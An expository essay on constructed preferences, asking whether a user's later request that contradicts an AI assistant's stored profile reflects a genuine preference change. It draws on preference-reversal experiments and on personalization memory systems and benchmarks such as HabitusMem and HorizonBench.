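# Constructed preferences and whether a user's change of preference can be genuine

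## What a constructed preference is, and the argument against a true update

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment, rather than one they already had and only needed to report. The idea comes from psychological research on decision making, and it matters for AI assistants that keep a record of what each user wants. When a user asks for something that contradicts the record, designers usually want to know whether the user's preference has really changed. If people often construct their preferences when asked, that question may not always have an answer.

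Suppose a user sets up an assistant in March and, on the settings form, chooses "challenge my arguments, do not reassure me" as the way it should treat their ideas. In September, in the middle of a chat, the same user writes "from now on be supportive and stop arguing with me". The words "from now on" mean the request isn't just for that evening, so the user has given two standing instructions, and the assistant can't follow both.

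The user may have changed over the six months, or they may want just what they wanted in March and have answered differently because the occasion was different. Both explanations assume that there is a fact about what the user preferred in March and another about what they prefer in September. Current personalization systems make the same assumption. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, models the user as a "latent preference state" that every interaction both reveals and updates. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built on long user histories, an isolated contradiction counts as noise and a repeated pattern can count as a real shift. Both classifications assume that the user has an underlying preference, which noise can obscure.

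Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think much of AI research treats preferences as stable things that people store internally and merely reveal when they choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find the same assumption in the standard method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' outputs, which takes for granted that each rater has a preference about the output and that the rating task captures it. They argue that anyone who wants to personalize a model to individual raters should first ask whether those raters have stable preferences.

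### The terms

A preference, as used here, is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. The user may enjoy both a good argument and encouragement, but they have a preference only if they rank one above the other as a way for the assistant to behave.

Philosophers and economists disagree about what such a ranking is. Mentalists take it to be a state of mind that can cause a choice. Behaviourists take it to be a pattern in the choices themselves and nothing more. Functionalists identify it by its role in producing behaviour, and count it as real if the best theory of that behaviour requires it. The disagreement matters for the September message because a mentalist can ask what was in the user's mind in March whether or not anyone had shown them a form. A behaviourist can consider only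 what the user chose or would have chosen, and two opposing choices give little basis for identifying a pattern.

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, such as a choice, a rating, a price, a form, or a question in chat. The September message also loosely counts, because something in the conversation got the user to state a ranking, although no one asked them a question. The profile is the record of what the user said earlier, in this case the answer on the March form. The later request is the newer instruction that contradicts the profile.

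A genuine update is a change in what the user prefers. The user might have learned something, such as that the assistant's objections are mostly nitpicking, and so rank support higher while caring about the same things as before. Or the user might now care less about being right and more about finishing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as two kinds of preference change, one through beliefs and one through values, and gives several reasons to think people's preferences really do change. Habit and imitation explain a good deal of behaviour, appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age, and most people remember loving things that now bore them. Self-restraint and the refinement of taste are also hard to make sense of if a person's motives never change. The argument below is consistent with all of this, because it concerns cases in which there may have been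 no ranking to change.

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer should give the same ranking. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 article that did much to establish the idea of constructed preferences, explains the principle with an analogy to weighing. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or by weighing each on a sliding scale and comparing the readings. Both methods give the same answer, which is part of the reason we can say that the objects have weights. But equivalent ways of asking about preferences often give different rankings. In a preference reversal, for example, people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

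The March and September answers do not violate procedure invariance on their own. If the user had filled in the form and written the message on the same afternoon, with nothing learned in between, the conflict would look like a result of how the questions were asked. But the answers are six months apart, and the user has often been argued with in that time. The way of asking, the date and the user's knowledge all changed together, so both explanations seem possible.

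### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, used an old baseball joke to lay out the possible views of what a person reports when answering a question about preferences, and Slovic put the passage at the head of his article. Three umpires are explaining how they call pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

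The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, possibly with some bias. The one who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last umpire represents the view that people commonly construct their values and preferences as they answer.

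The same contradiction means something different on each view. If a preference is like a temperature, the March and September answers are two readings. The preference may have changed, or one of the readings may have been wrong, and there is a fact about which happened, even if nobody can find it out. If people know their preferences the way they know that seven times eight is fifty-six, they can't misread them, so two sincere answers can conflict only if the preference changed. If the user had no preference until asked, the form led them to make one ranking and the chat led them to make another, and neither answer is a misreport because there was no existing preference to report.

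Tversky and Thaler judged the research on preference reversals most compatible with the view that people commonly construct their preferences when asked for them. They were arguing against the traditional assumption that a decision maker has a fixed order of preference, which any reliable procedure will capture.

Slovic drew the same lesson but limited it to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In those decisions, he argues, people don't read their preferences off a "master list". He does not claim that a lifelong tea drinker constructs a preference for tea over coffee every morning. Someone filling in the settings form may never have had to rank challenge against reassurance from a machine, and they have things they care about on both sides. That makes the decision look more like choosing a job than choosing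 tea, though this is a judgement about the case and no experiment has settled it.

### Two meanings of "constructed"

Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, distinguish two senses in which a preference can be constructed. It can vary with context, or the person can calculate it while judging or choosing. Either claim is easily mistaken for the claim that no preference exists. They argue that preferences are always constructed in the first sense, because context influences nearly every part of the process. Calculation is a matter of degree, and how much a person does depends on their goals, cognitive limits and experience.

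People can have settled preferences even when their choices depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds a single apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her preferences are settled in both cases, since she would like an apple but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

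Like Erna, an assistant's user may want hard criticism of a draft but none on the night before a funeral. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, is based on this possibility. Each test pair keeps the request and a still-valid preference fixed and varies only the situation, so the assistant should apply the preference in one version and set it aside in the other. The eight models tested applied it in both versions in 71 to 92 percent of the pairs for which they wrote their own replies. This is a failure to detect when a preference applies, and calling it a failure makes sense only if the preference can persist when the context changes.

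Context can also carry information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, review evidence that people treat a default option as an implicit recommendation from whoever set it. If "challenge my arguments" was already ticked on the March form, the user may reasonably have taken that as advice from people who knew the product. Someone with settled aims can therefore still give a sensible answer that depends on the form in this way.

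Having to work out a preference doesn't show that it was missing either. Most people have to calculate 17 times 24, but the answer was 408 before they started. Similarly, a person may need a minute to see which of two options serves what they care about, even though what they care about already determines the answer. McKenzie and colleagues add that no norm of rationality requires people to have a ready-made value for every possible object, and that someone could construct preferences as they went along and still be perfectly consistent. Such a person would give the same ranking under every equivalent way of asking. A functionalist, at least, would have little reason to deny that they have preferences.

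So the claim that no preference existed needs something stronger than either meaning. The person has to be calculating an answer, and what they brought to the calculation has to leave the result open, so that the way of asking can tip it without telling them anything relevant. Philosophers who study the logic of preference call a gap in someone's ranking uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to fill it, perhaps because a complete ranking lies behind it and the person has yet to think it through. A gap is multiply resolvable if there are several ways to fill it and nothing determines which one the person will arrive at. The last umpire's picture fits multiply resolvable gaps. The user in March may have wanted both to be right and to feel capable, without having settled how much of one to give up for the other. A form that mentions arguments brings up the first concern, and a bruising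 chat brings up the second.

A constructed answer gives partial information about a person because it draws on considerations they really do weigh, though it may not hold in the next context. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Their example is a rater who gives wildly different scores to a routine greeting.

### The argument

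With these distinctions in place, the case against a true update takes four steps.

1. A genuine update needs two preferences, an earlier one and a later one that differs from it.
2. Each of them exists, in the sense an update needs, only if the person had the ranking before the asking began.
3. Many preferences fail this condition, because people have no such ranking until the asking leads them to build one.
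4. So for those preferences there is no update to detect.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 rests on the idea that something can be detected only if it exists independently of the detecting. If the September conversation produced the September ranking, then comparing it with the March answer only compares two answers, each produced on its own occasion. It doesn't show whether a separate, underlying preference changed in between. Premise 3 is empirical. It is limited to "many" cases, so the conclusion is too, and the argument doesn't apply to plenty of ordinary updates.

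Premise 3 also has to cover both dates. If the form had left the user with a ranking that lasted through the summer, as a pitch stays a strike once the umpire has called it, then by September the user would have had an earlier preference to depart from. The argument works only if people build the ranking again each time, without keeping the old one.

If the argument works, more data about the user would not help. Even with a perfect record of everything the user did between March and September, an assistant would have no true update to find, just as a perfect camera could not show what a pitch was before the call if the last umpire is right. Slovic raises the underlying worry when he asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures give different orderings.

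To draw advice for assistants from the argument, one must also assume that the later request should override the profile only if the user's preference has changed. Without that assumption, an assistant could have good reason to follow the September message, or to stay with the March form, whether or not the preference has changed.

The five positions on this argument differ in which steps they accept. People who think the user has a current preference for the assistant to infer reject premise 3, at least for the preferences that assistants deal with. They think the user already had a ranking, and that the form and the chat each captured it imperfectly. People who think preferences are built when someone asks about them accept all four steps.

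A third group rejects premise 2. They accept that the user constructed the answer, but they think a lasting disposition came first and helped shape it, and that having such a disposition is enough to have a preference. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, try to combine constructed and inherent preferences in this way. On this view, if the disposition shifted between March and September, the user has updated, however much they improvised the wording of either answer.

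Someone who holds that a request is a decision would reject premise 1. On this view, the change is genuine because the user has decided again. The September message can replace the March form just as a new will replaces an old one, without anyone asking what the person inwardly preferred when making each.

Someone who holds the remaining position can accept the whole argument but reject the added assumption about when a request should displace a profile. They would weigh each answer by how the user came to it. Slovic suggests a similar view when, discussing methods for helping people with hard choices, he says that "truth ultimately resides in the process". He also quotes a proposal that people who design surveys of environmental values should act as architects who build a defensible answer rather than archaeologists who uncover one. Someone with this view would want to know whether the user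 understood the options on the March form, and what happened in the chat just before the user asked the assistant to stop arguing.

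## The view that the user has a current preference to be inferred

The most direct reply to the argument is to deny premise 3 and hold that the user had a ranking in March and has one in September, whether or not anyone asks about it. The assistant can't observe the ranking but can infer it from what the user says and does.

People often talk as if they have existing preferences that they can discover. Someone takes a job for the salary, is miserable by Christmas, and says it was never what they wanted. The remark makes sense only if they already had a preference and were wrong about it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) gives a more modest example. One of the three had never eaten celeriac and expected to dislike it, but liked it very much when she tried it. Eating it corrected her false belief about her own taste, without anyone rewording a question.

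People can also sometimes say which of two conflicting answers they stand by. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) reprints emails in which the psychologist described this happening with two questions about buying a theatre ticket. One asks people whether they would buy a new ticket after losing the first. The other asks whether they would still buy a ticket after losing cash worth the price of the ticket. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes when asked about the lost cash. People who were asked about the cash first said yes to both. If both answers were equally good constructions, it would be hard to explain why people gave up one and kept the other.

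Kahneman called this an informal observation, and he didn't think it held everywhere. When he and his colleagues showed people their own contradictory answers to a problem about lives saved and lives lost, the people were dumbfounded and had no sense that either answer was the real one. Sugden doubts the idea more generally, because a person's judgement about which answer is truly theirs may also depend on context. For example, the assistant's user might say on a bad evening that they had always wanted support, and say the opposite the next morning.

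The view is more plausible for familiar things. Delaney and colleagues cite research in which people predicted their own enjoyment fairly well when the experience was familiar and close at hand, and Slovic never extended his claim about construction to such choices. Many of the things people ask assistants for are familiar in this way. Lu and colleagues describe a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that worked from fragments of the history, such as past purchases and a bad review, ordered the wrong wine or none at all. This user seems to have had a preference about Penfolds before the assistant asked.

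The same goes for an outdated profile. If someone has lost interest in a topic and the assistant keeps bringing it up, the obvious description of the assistant's mistake is that it hasn't kept up with a change in the user's preference.

### The hidden state in HabitusMem

HabitusMem, the memory system that Lu and colleagues built, comes with a mathematical statement of this view. At any moment the user is in some state $z$, which includes lasting dispositions, present circumstances and explicit constraints. The assistant never sees $z$. It sees only observations $o$, such as statements, choices, corrections and requests. Its belief $b$ assigns a probability to each state the user might be in, given everything observed so far, and each new observation revises the belief. If there is a finite list of possible states, the revision works like this:

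$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto P(o \mid z) \sum_{y} P(y \to z)\, b_{\text{old}}(y)$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The assistant starts with its previous belief, $b_{\text{old}}$. The transition term, $P(y \to z)$, is the probability that a user in state $y$ moves to state $z$ between interactions, so it allows for the user having changed. The sum covers every state the user might have started from. The observation term, $P(o \mid z)$, is the probability that a user in state $z$ would say or do what this user has just done. Multiplying by this term gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

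Some invented numbers show how this would work for the September message. Suppose a user can prefer only challenge or support. After the March form, the assistant is 90 percent sure the user prefers challenge, and it assumes a 20 percent chance of a switch from either preference to the other over six months. Before reading the message, it should put challenge at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and support at 0.26. Suppose also that 60 percent of users who prefer support would write such a message, but only 10 percent of those who prefer challenge would. Support then has a weight of 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.156 and challenge a weight of 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074, so the probability of support is about 68 percent. But people who like being challenged also get fed up at the end of a long argument. If 30 percent of them would write the message, the probability of support falls to about 41 percent.

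So the two explanations of the September message correspond to different terms in the equation. A genuine update is a transition to a new state, while a different answer from an unchanged user is a misleading observation. The equation has no term for a user who had no ranking at all, and the calculation would still produce a percentage for that user. The equation also has no variable for how the user is asked, although a designer could add one.

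Lu and colleagues use the equation as a guide to what a memory should contain. HabitusMem doesn't compute it, because they consider exact inference over conversations intractable. Instead, a language model reads the user's history and current request, and writes a list of records for a second model, the agent that answers the user. Each record has four fields. The claim is a statement about the user. The evidence field lists the observations behind the claim, so the agent can distinguish something the user has said many times from a guess based on one choice. The scope is the situations in which the claim applies. The status is active, superseded or retracted.

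Scope and status separate a one-off instruction from a change of preference. If a user orders oat milk and the scope is "this delivery only", the agent uses the record to get the quantity right for that delivery and ignores it afterwards. The user's earlier preference stays active. A preference is superseded when the user has since expressed a different one on the same topic, even if the old one applied everywhere. A preference is retracted when the user asks the assistant to stop using it, though a person who tells the assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture may go on loving it.

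In the running example, the September message would lead to two records. One would contain the wish for challenge, with the March form as evidence and the status "superseded". The other would contain the wish for support, with a general scope because the user wrote "from now on". If the user had written "go easy on me tonight" instead, the March record would have stayed active, and the new one would have covered only that evening.

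The model that writes the records learns from labelled examples when to mark a preference as superseded. The examples come from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark built around personas with annotated preferences. In the template for an update, the evidence is the "latest statement", the scope is "always", and the new preference supersedes the earlier one on that topic. The template does not include the equation's weighing, in which a strong earlier belief can outweigh a recent statement.

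Lu and colleagues tested the fields with short constructed histories, ten for each condition. When the user had replaced a preference, both agents answered nine out of ten questions correctly. When the user had retracted one, one agent answered only one out of ten correctly and the other only two, even though the records contained the retraction. On the full PersonaMem-v2 test, the fields raised accuracy by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points over plain bullet points, which is modest support for keeping records this way. The results don't show whether people have hidden preferences, because the annotations already specified what each persona preferred.

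Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, use a numerical test for changes in a user's preferences. Their system scores each turn of a conversation on five features: tone, length, emotion, information density and formality. For each feature, it keeps an average over a recent window and a slower average that gives old turns gradually less weight. It divides the gap between the two averages by a measure of how much they vary, and a large enough result can trigger an update. But the system measures length, density and formality on the assistant's replies, so if the assistant became wordier for a reason unrelated to the user's preference, the system could still register a change in that preference.

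### A benchmark with known answers

Testing whether an assistant can infer a user's current preference requires knowing what that preference is. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) accept that real conversations can't supply this, since the same history can fit several different sequences of user states. Instead, their program first sets what a simulated user prefers and when that changes, and then has a language model write six months of conversation to match.

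Each simulated user has a set of preferences that only life events can change. An event has a 15 percent chance of changing any, a figure Li and colleagues based on a 13-week study of 160 people. When preferences change, two to five related ones change together. The user then mentions the event in conversation without stating the new preferences, although the user may express them in later conversations.

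One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks for emotional support and likes it in the form of stories. Her restaurant then has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model being tested must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan for the next day, and one of the wrong ones is a vivid story of the kind she used to like.

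When a user expressed a preference that later changed, the old preference appears as a wrong option, which lets Li and colleagues see whether a model is relying on outdated information. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, with histories averaging about 4,300 turns. To make sure the questions depend on the history, Li and colleagues kept only those that five models all got wrong without seeing it. This filter removed about nine in ten candidate questions and explains how a model can score below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

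Claude-opus-4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8 percent correctly, and ten models scored below 20 percent. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old preference 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent if their errors had been spread evenly. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. But the averages were about 25 and 28 percent correct, a difference of only 2.7 points, so most of the difficulty isn't specific to change.

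In the revision, Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, gpt-6-astra and gemini-4-argon, on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. They gave the models the full history, then only the relevant conversations, and then those conversations plus one sentence in which the user says their preference has changed and what it is now.

| What the model read | gpt-6-astra | gemini-4-argon |
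|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models did no better when the history was cut down to the relevant part, so its length wasn't the problem. They did do better when an added sentence told them the new preference, and a paraphrase that conveyed the preference without naming it helped almost as much. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user now prefers are separate abilities. The September message is closer to the added sentence than to the hints in the original conversations, since the user says outright what they want from then on. An assistant that struggles with HorizonBench might still easily work out what this user is asking for.

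The benchmark can't show that the September user has a preference to find. The correct answer to each question is correct because the program assigned that value to the simulated user. Li and colleagues describe all five replies to the restaurant owner as suited to the moment, and only her stored state makes the plan right and the story wrong. They acknowledge research showing that people partly construct preferences in context, but their simulated users don't. Each has a definite value for every preference at all times and keeps it until a life event changes it. The benchmark therefore measures how well models infer a current preference on the assumption, which the argument disputes, that the user has one.

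Li and colleagues checked whether people could work out the new preferences. For each of 60 questions, three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then picked which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority agreed with the program on 86.7 percent of the questions, and all three did on 70 percent. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. On the questions that all three annotators got right, the 25 models averaged only 29.9 percent, so unclear questions don't explain the low scores.

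This is good evidence that people can see how the life events suggest the new preferences, but weaker evidence about anyone's actual preferences. The annotators were saying what they would expect of a person in that position, and people can agree about that even if the person has never ranked the options, or ranks them differently from week to week. For example, most people would expect a new chief executive to want shorter answers, but a particular chief executive may not.

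### Discovering what one wants

If people already have preferences, their inconsistent answers need an explanation. The economist Charles Plott offered one, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He proposed that each person has coherent underlying preferences but doesn't necessarily know them. On unfamiliar tasks, people make mistakes and are prone to all kinds of bias. With enough practice, feedback and reason to care about the outcome, they make considered choices that reflect what they preferred all along.

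On this view, preference reversals would be beginners' errors. Few people have put a price on a gamble, so it isn't surprising if they choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Their answers should become consistent as they gain experience.

Delaney and colleagues turned this into a formal model. A person they call Alice has a true utility function $u(x \mid B)$, which says how much she would get out of any bundle of goods $x$. The parameters $B$ represent her tastes and never change. But Alice doesn't know $B$. At time $t$ she acts on an estimate, $B^t$, and chooses the bundle $x^*$ that looks best according to the estimate. Her loss from not knowing her own tastes is the difference between the best she could have done and what she gets:

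$$\Delta u_t = \max_x u(x \mid B) - u(x^* \mid B)$$

Alice corrects her estimate of how much she likes a good by consuming it. But she never voluntarily consumes what she expects to dislike, so she never finds out when that expectation is wrong. Her choices can become perfectly regular while she still misses things she would have loved. The model predicts that choices will be least stable among inexperienced people and for things people seldom choose, such as houses.

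An assistant's user profile could keep someone in Alice's position. Suppose a user ticked "be supportive" in March because they expected to hate being argued with. An assistant that followed the profile faithfully would never give them a reason to think otherwise, so six months of contented use would not show that they were right.

The hypothesis allows a third account of what happened between March and September. The user's underlying preference may have been the same throughout, and the March answer may have been a sincere mistake about it. The user then learned from six months of objections what being challenged by a machine is like. In this case the user's preference hasn't changed, so there was no genuine update, but the September answer is still the better one.

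Kahneman objected to the hypothesis in 1996. According to Sugden, he complained that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when they acted irrationally, and used psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance even when they judge correctly. Similarly, whatever causes a preference reversal may also be at work when a person's answers are consistent. Consistent answers therefore need an explanation too, and a hidden preference is only one possibility.

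### Whether markets reveal preferences or train them

The best evidence for discovery comes from experiments that eliminated preference reversals. Earlier attempts with higher stakes and clearer instructions had failed. According to Slovic, Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether succeeded by using market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid in an auction where the winner trades at the next-best bid, so that nobody gains by misstating what a gamble is worth to them. In the first round, people reversed their preferences in the usual way, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining inconsistencies ran in both directions instead of mostly in the typical one. This is what Plott's hypothesis predicts.

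But Cox and Grether also tried repetition without a market, in a task where each person priced gambles alone and a random draw decided whether they traded. The results resembled the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth, so the market seems to have had an effect beyond that of practice. In a market, people get feedback on how their bids turn out, which could help them discover what they want. They also see what everyone else is bidding.

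Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, proposed that people might simply be responding to the prices they see. On this "shaping" hypothesis, someone who starts without a clear idea of what a thing is worth takes the market price as a cue and adjusts towards it. Their bids become orderly because the market has trained them, and no underlying preference has come to light. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, writes a simple version as

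$$b_{i,t} = b_{i,t-1} + \theta\,(p_{i,t-1} - b_{i,t-1})$$

where $b_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s bid in round $t$, $p_{i,t-1}$ is the last price they saw, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how far they move towards it.

Tufano designed an experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart. He paid 200 students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sugary soft drink. Everyone first had to swallow a 30 millilitre sample, so they knew how bad it was. He then divided them at random into small markets of five or seven people, and in each of six rounds they said how much money they would need to drink another 60 millilitres. The middle bid set the price. If people were discovering their true distaste for the mixture, average bids should have been similar across markets, because people were assigned to them at random. If the price was shaping their bids, the bids in each market should have drifted towards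 their own level.

Bids in the different markets diverged over time. In the first round, which market a person was in accounted for 17 percent of the variation in bids, no more than chance would explain. By the sixth round it accounted for 57 percent, and bids within each market had moved closer together. The participants' answers had become steadier, but the amounts they settled on depended on the market they had been assigned to.

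Defenders of discovered preferences can reasonably reply that people in the experiment knew whether they liked vinegar and Lucozade. They lacked a figure in pounds, and a price is an obvious place to get one. People might have settled rankings of drinks and still be open to suggestion about what the drinks are worth. The result is a serious problem for the idea that markets reveal exact valuations, but a smaller one for the idea that people know what they like.

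Other experiments make it harder to interpret the disappearance of preference reversals as people discovering their true preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, found that repeated markets eroded the gap between buying and selling prices but left preference reversals in place. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports two experiments in which a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversal and more of it produced the opposite one. If the experimenters had stopped after the moderate amount, people would have seemed to be arriving at their true preferences. The two experiments strongly supported the idea that people bid lower after a bad result, but gave little support to the idea that bids follow prices. So the shaping hypothesis, in the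 form Tufano tested, doesn't fully explain the results either.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues found that uninformative price cues changed what people were willing to bid, and that further experience sometimes strengthened the effect. Together, the experiments show that repetition can make people consistent, but not that their consistency reflects a preference they had from the start. So a user who asks an assistant for support every day from September onwards may have discovered what they like, or may have got used to asking for it.

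### The verdict on March and September

Someone who thinks the user has a current preference would normally follow the September message, because it is a recent and explicit standing instruction. By September the user also had much more experience of having a machine argue with them, which in March they could only imagine. They may have changed their mind over the summer, or they may have preferred support all along and only found out then. Either way they now rank support higher, so the difference doesn't matter for deciding how to behave in October.

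The verdict would be different if the message were poor evidence of what the user prefers. Perhaps they had thanked the assistant for its objections all summer and wrote the message at the end of an especially harsh exchange. The assistant might then infer that the March ranking still holds, be gentler for the evening, and return to challenging them later. It could also ask the user what they prefer.

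When the evidence is mixed, the assistant should also consider how bad each mistake would be. With the invented figures above, it is 68 percent confident that the user prefers support, so it should follow the September message unless wrongly withholding criticism is more than about twice as bad as wrongly giving it. Either way, one of the two answers fits the user's present ranking better, and an assistant that acts on the other has made a mistake even if the user never complains.

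## The view that preferences are built when the question is asked

Someone who accepts all four steps of the argument thinks the user may have no current ranking that either answer could match. This view draws on a long series of experiments, in many of which people contradicted themselves in a single sitting about options that hadn't changed.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

In the late 1960s Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people judged gambles differently depending on the kind of answer they had to give. As Slovic recounts, people's choices and ratings of attractiveness depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while their prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They reasoned that they could design pairs of gambles in which a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices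 in gambling decisions* (1971) reports three laboratory experiments in which this often happened.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran it as a game, and the players bought their own chips, mostly at 5 or 10 cents each. Forty-four people finished at least one game, and seven of them worked as dealers in the city. One of the pairs of bets looked like this:

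| | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Chance of losing | Amount to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

Someone who played either bet many times would gain nine chips a go on average:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24 = 9 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5 = 9$$

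Players first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A spin of the roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise the player had to play it. The price determined whether the player sold but not how much they received, so nobody could gain by misstating it.

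For this pair, players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was almost the same, at 87 percent, so knowing which bet someone had chosen was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 81 percent of the time. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safer bet higher, occurred only 10 percent of the time. Carelessness should have made the two rates more similar.

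Lichtenstein and Slovic also included bets that lose money on average, to address the objection that people who enjoy gambling might ask too much for every bet so that they can keep it and play. With these bets, that habit would work against the predicted reversal. Players still reversed their preferences. When they had chosen the bet with the large possible loss, they later priced it as the worse of the two 76 percent of the time. This result is somewhat less secure because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs of prices. In most of those pairs, a player had given one bet a positive value and the other a negative one.

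Slovic adds that some people stuck to their contradictory answers, and that an experimenter could use them as "money pumps". Suppose a player values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather have the safer bet. The experimenter sells them the long shot for 12, lets them swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. The player has lost four chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades.

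### Attempts to make the reversals go away

Economists had good reason to doubt the result, since their theories assume that a person has one ranking however the question is asked. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. (Charles Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis.) They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, participants still reversed their preferences.

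Other experimenters then tried larger payoffs, or laid the money on a desk in front of the participant. Displaying the money made reversals somewhat less common, but neither change eliminated them. Experimenters finally eliminated them by using repeated markets, which may have trained people to be consistent.

A reversal can come about in two ways. A person's preferences might be circular, so that no ranking fits them. Or the person might have one consistent ranking when choosing and a different one when pricing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash as a third option. For example, a player might choose the safer bet but price it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. The experimenter then asks the player to choose between each bet and 10 chips, an amount between the two prices.

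| Long shot or 10 chips? | Safer bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 chips | The preferences form a circle |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | The price of the long shot was too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The price of the safer bet was too low |
| 10 chips | Safer bet | Both prices were off |

In the first row the player prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the safer bet. In the second row the player takes 10 chips over the long shot, after saying the long shot was worth 12 chips. "Too high" here means only higher than the player's own choices imply. Slovic says the label does not imply that the choices show the true preference and the prices are mistaken.

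Between 40 and 50 percent of responses were reversals, in line with earlier studies. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from overpricing the long shot. So most of these people had an orderly ranking for each way of asking, but it is hard to say which ranking, if either, was their own.

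### Why the way of asking changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was anchoring, in which a person starts from a convenient number and adjusts it. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount to win, then lowers the figure to allow for the chance of losing. If they don't lower it enough, a bet that can pay 79 chips ends up with a higher price than one that can pay 12. With an unattractive bet, they start with the amount to lose and don't raise the figure enough. They don't anchor this way when choosing between bets, because a choice doesn't require a number.

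Psychologists still argue about the role of adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 participants that failed to confirm a predicted effect of time on anchoring, and recommends discarding the model in its current form. These results cast doubt on that account of how the anchor works, but not on the pattern of prices in Las Vegas, which has other explanations.

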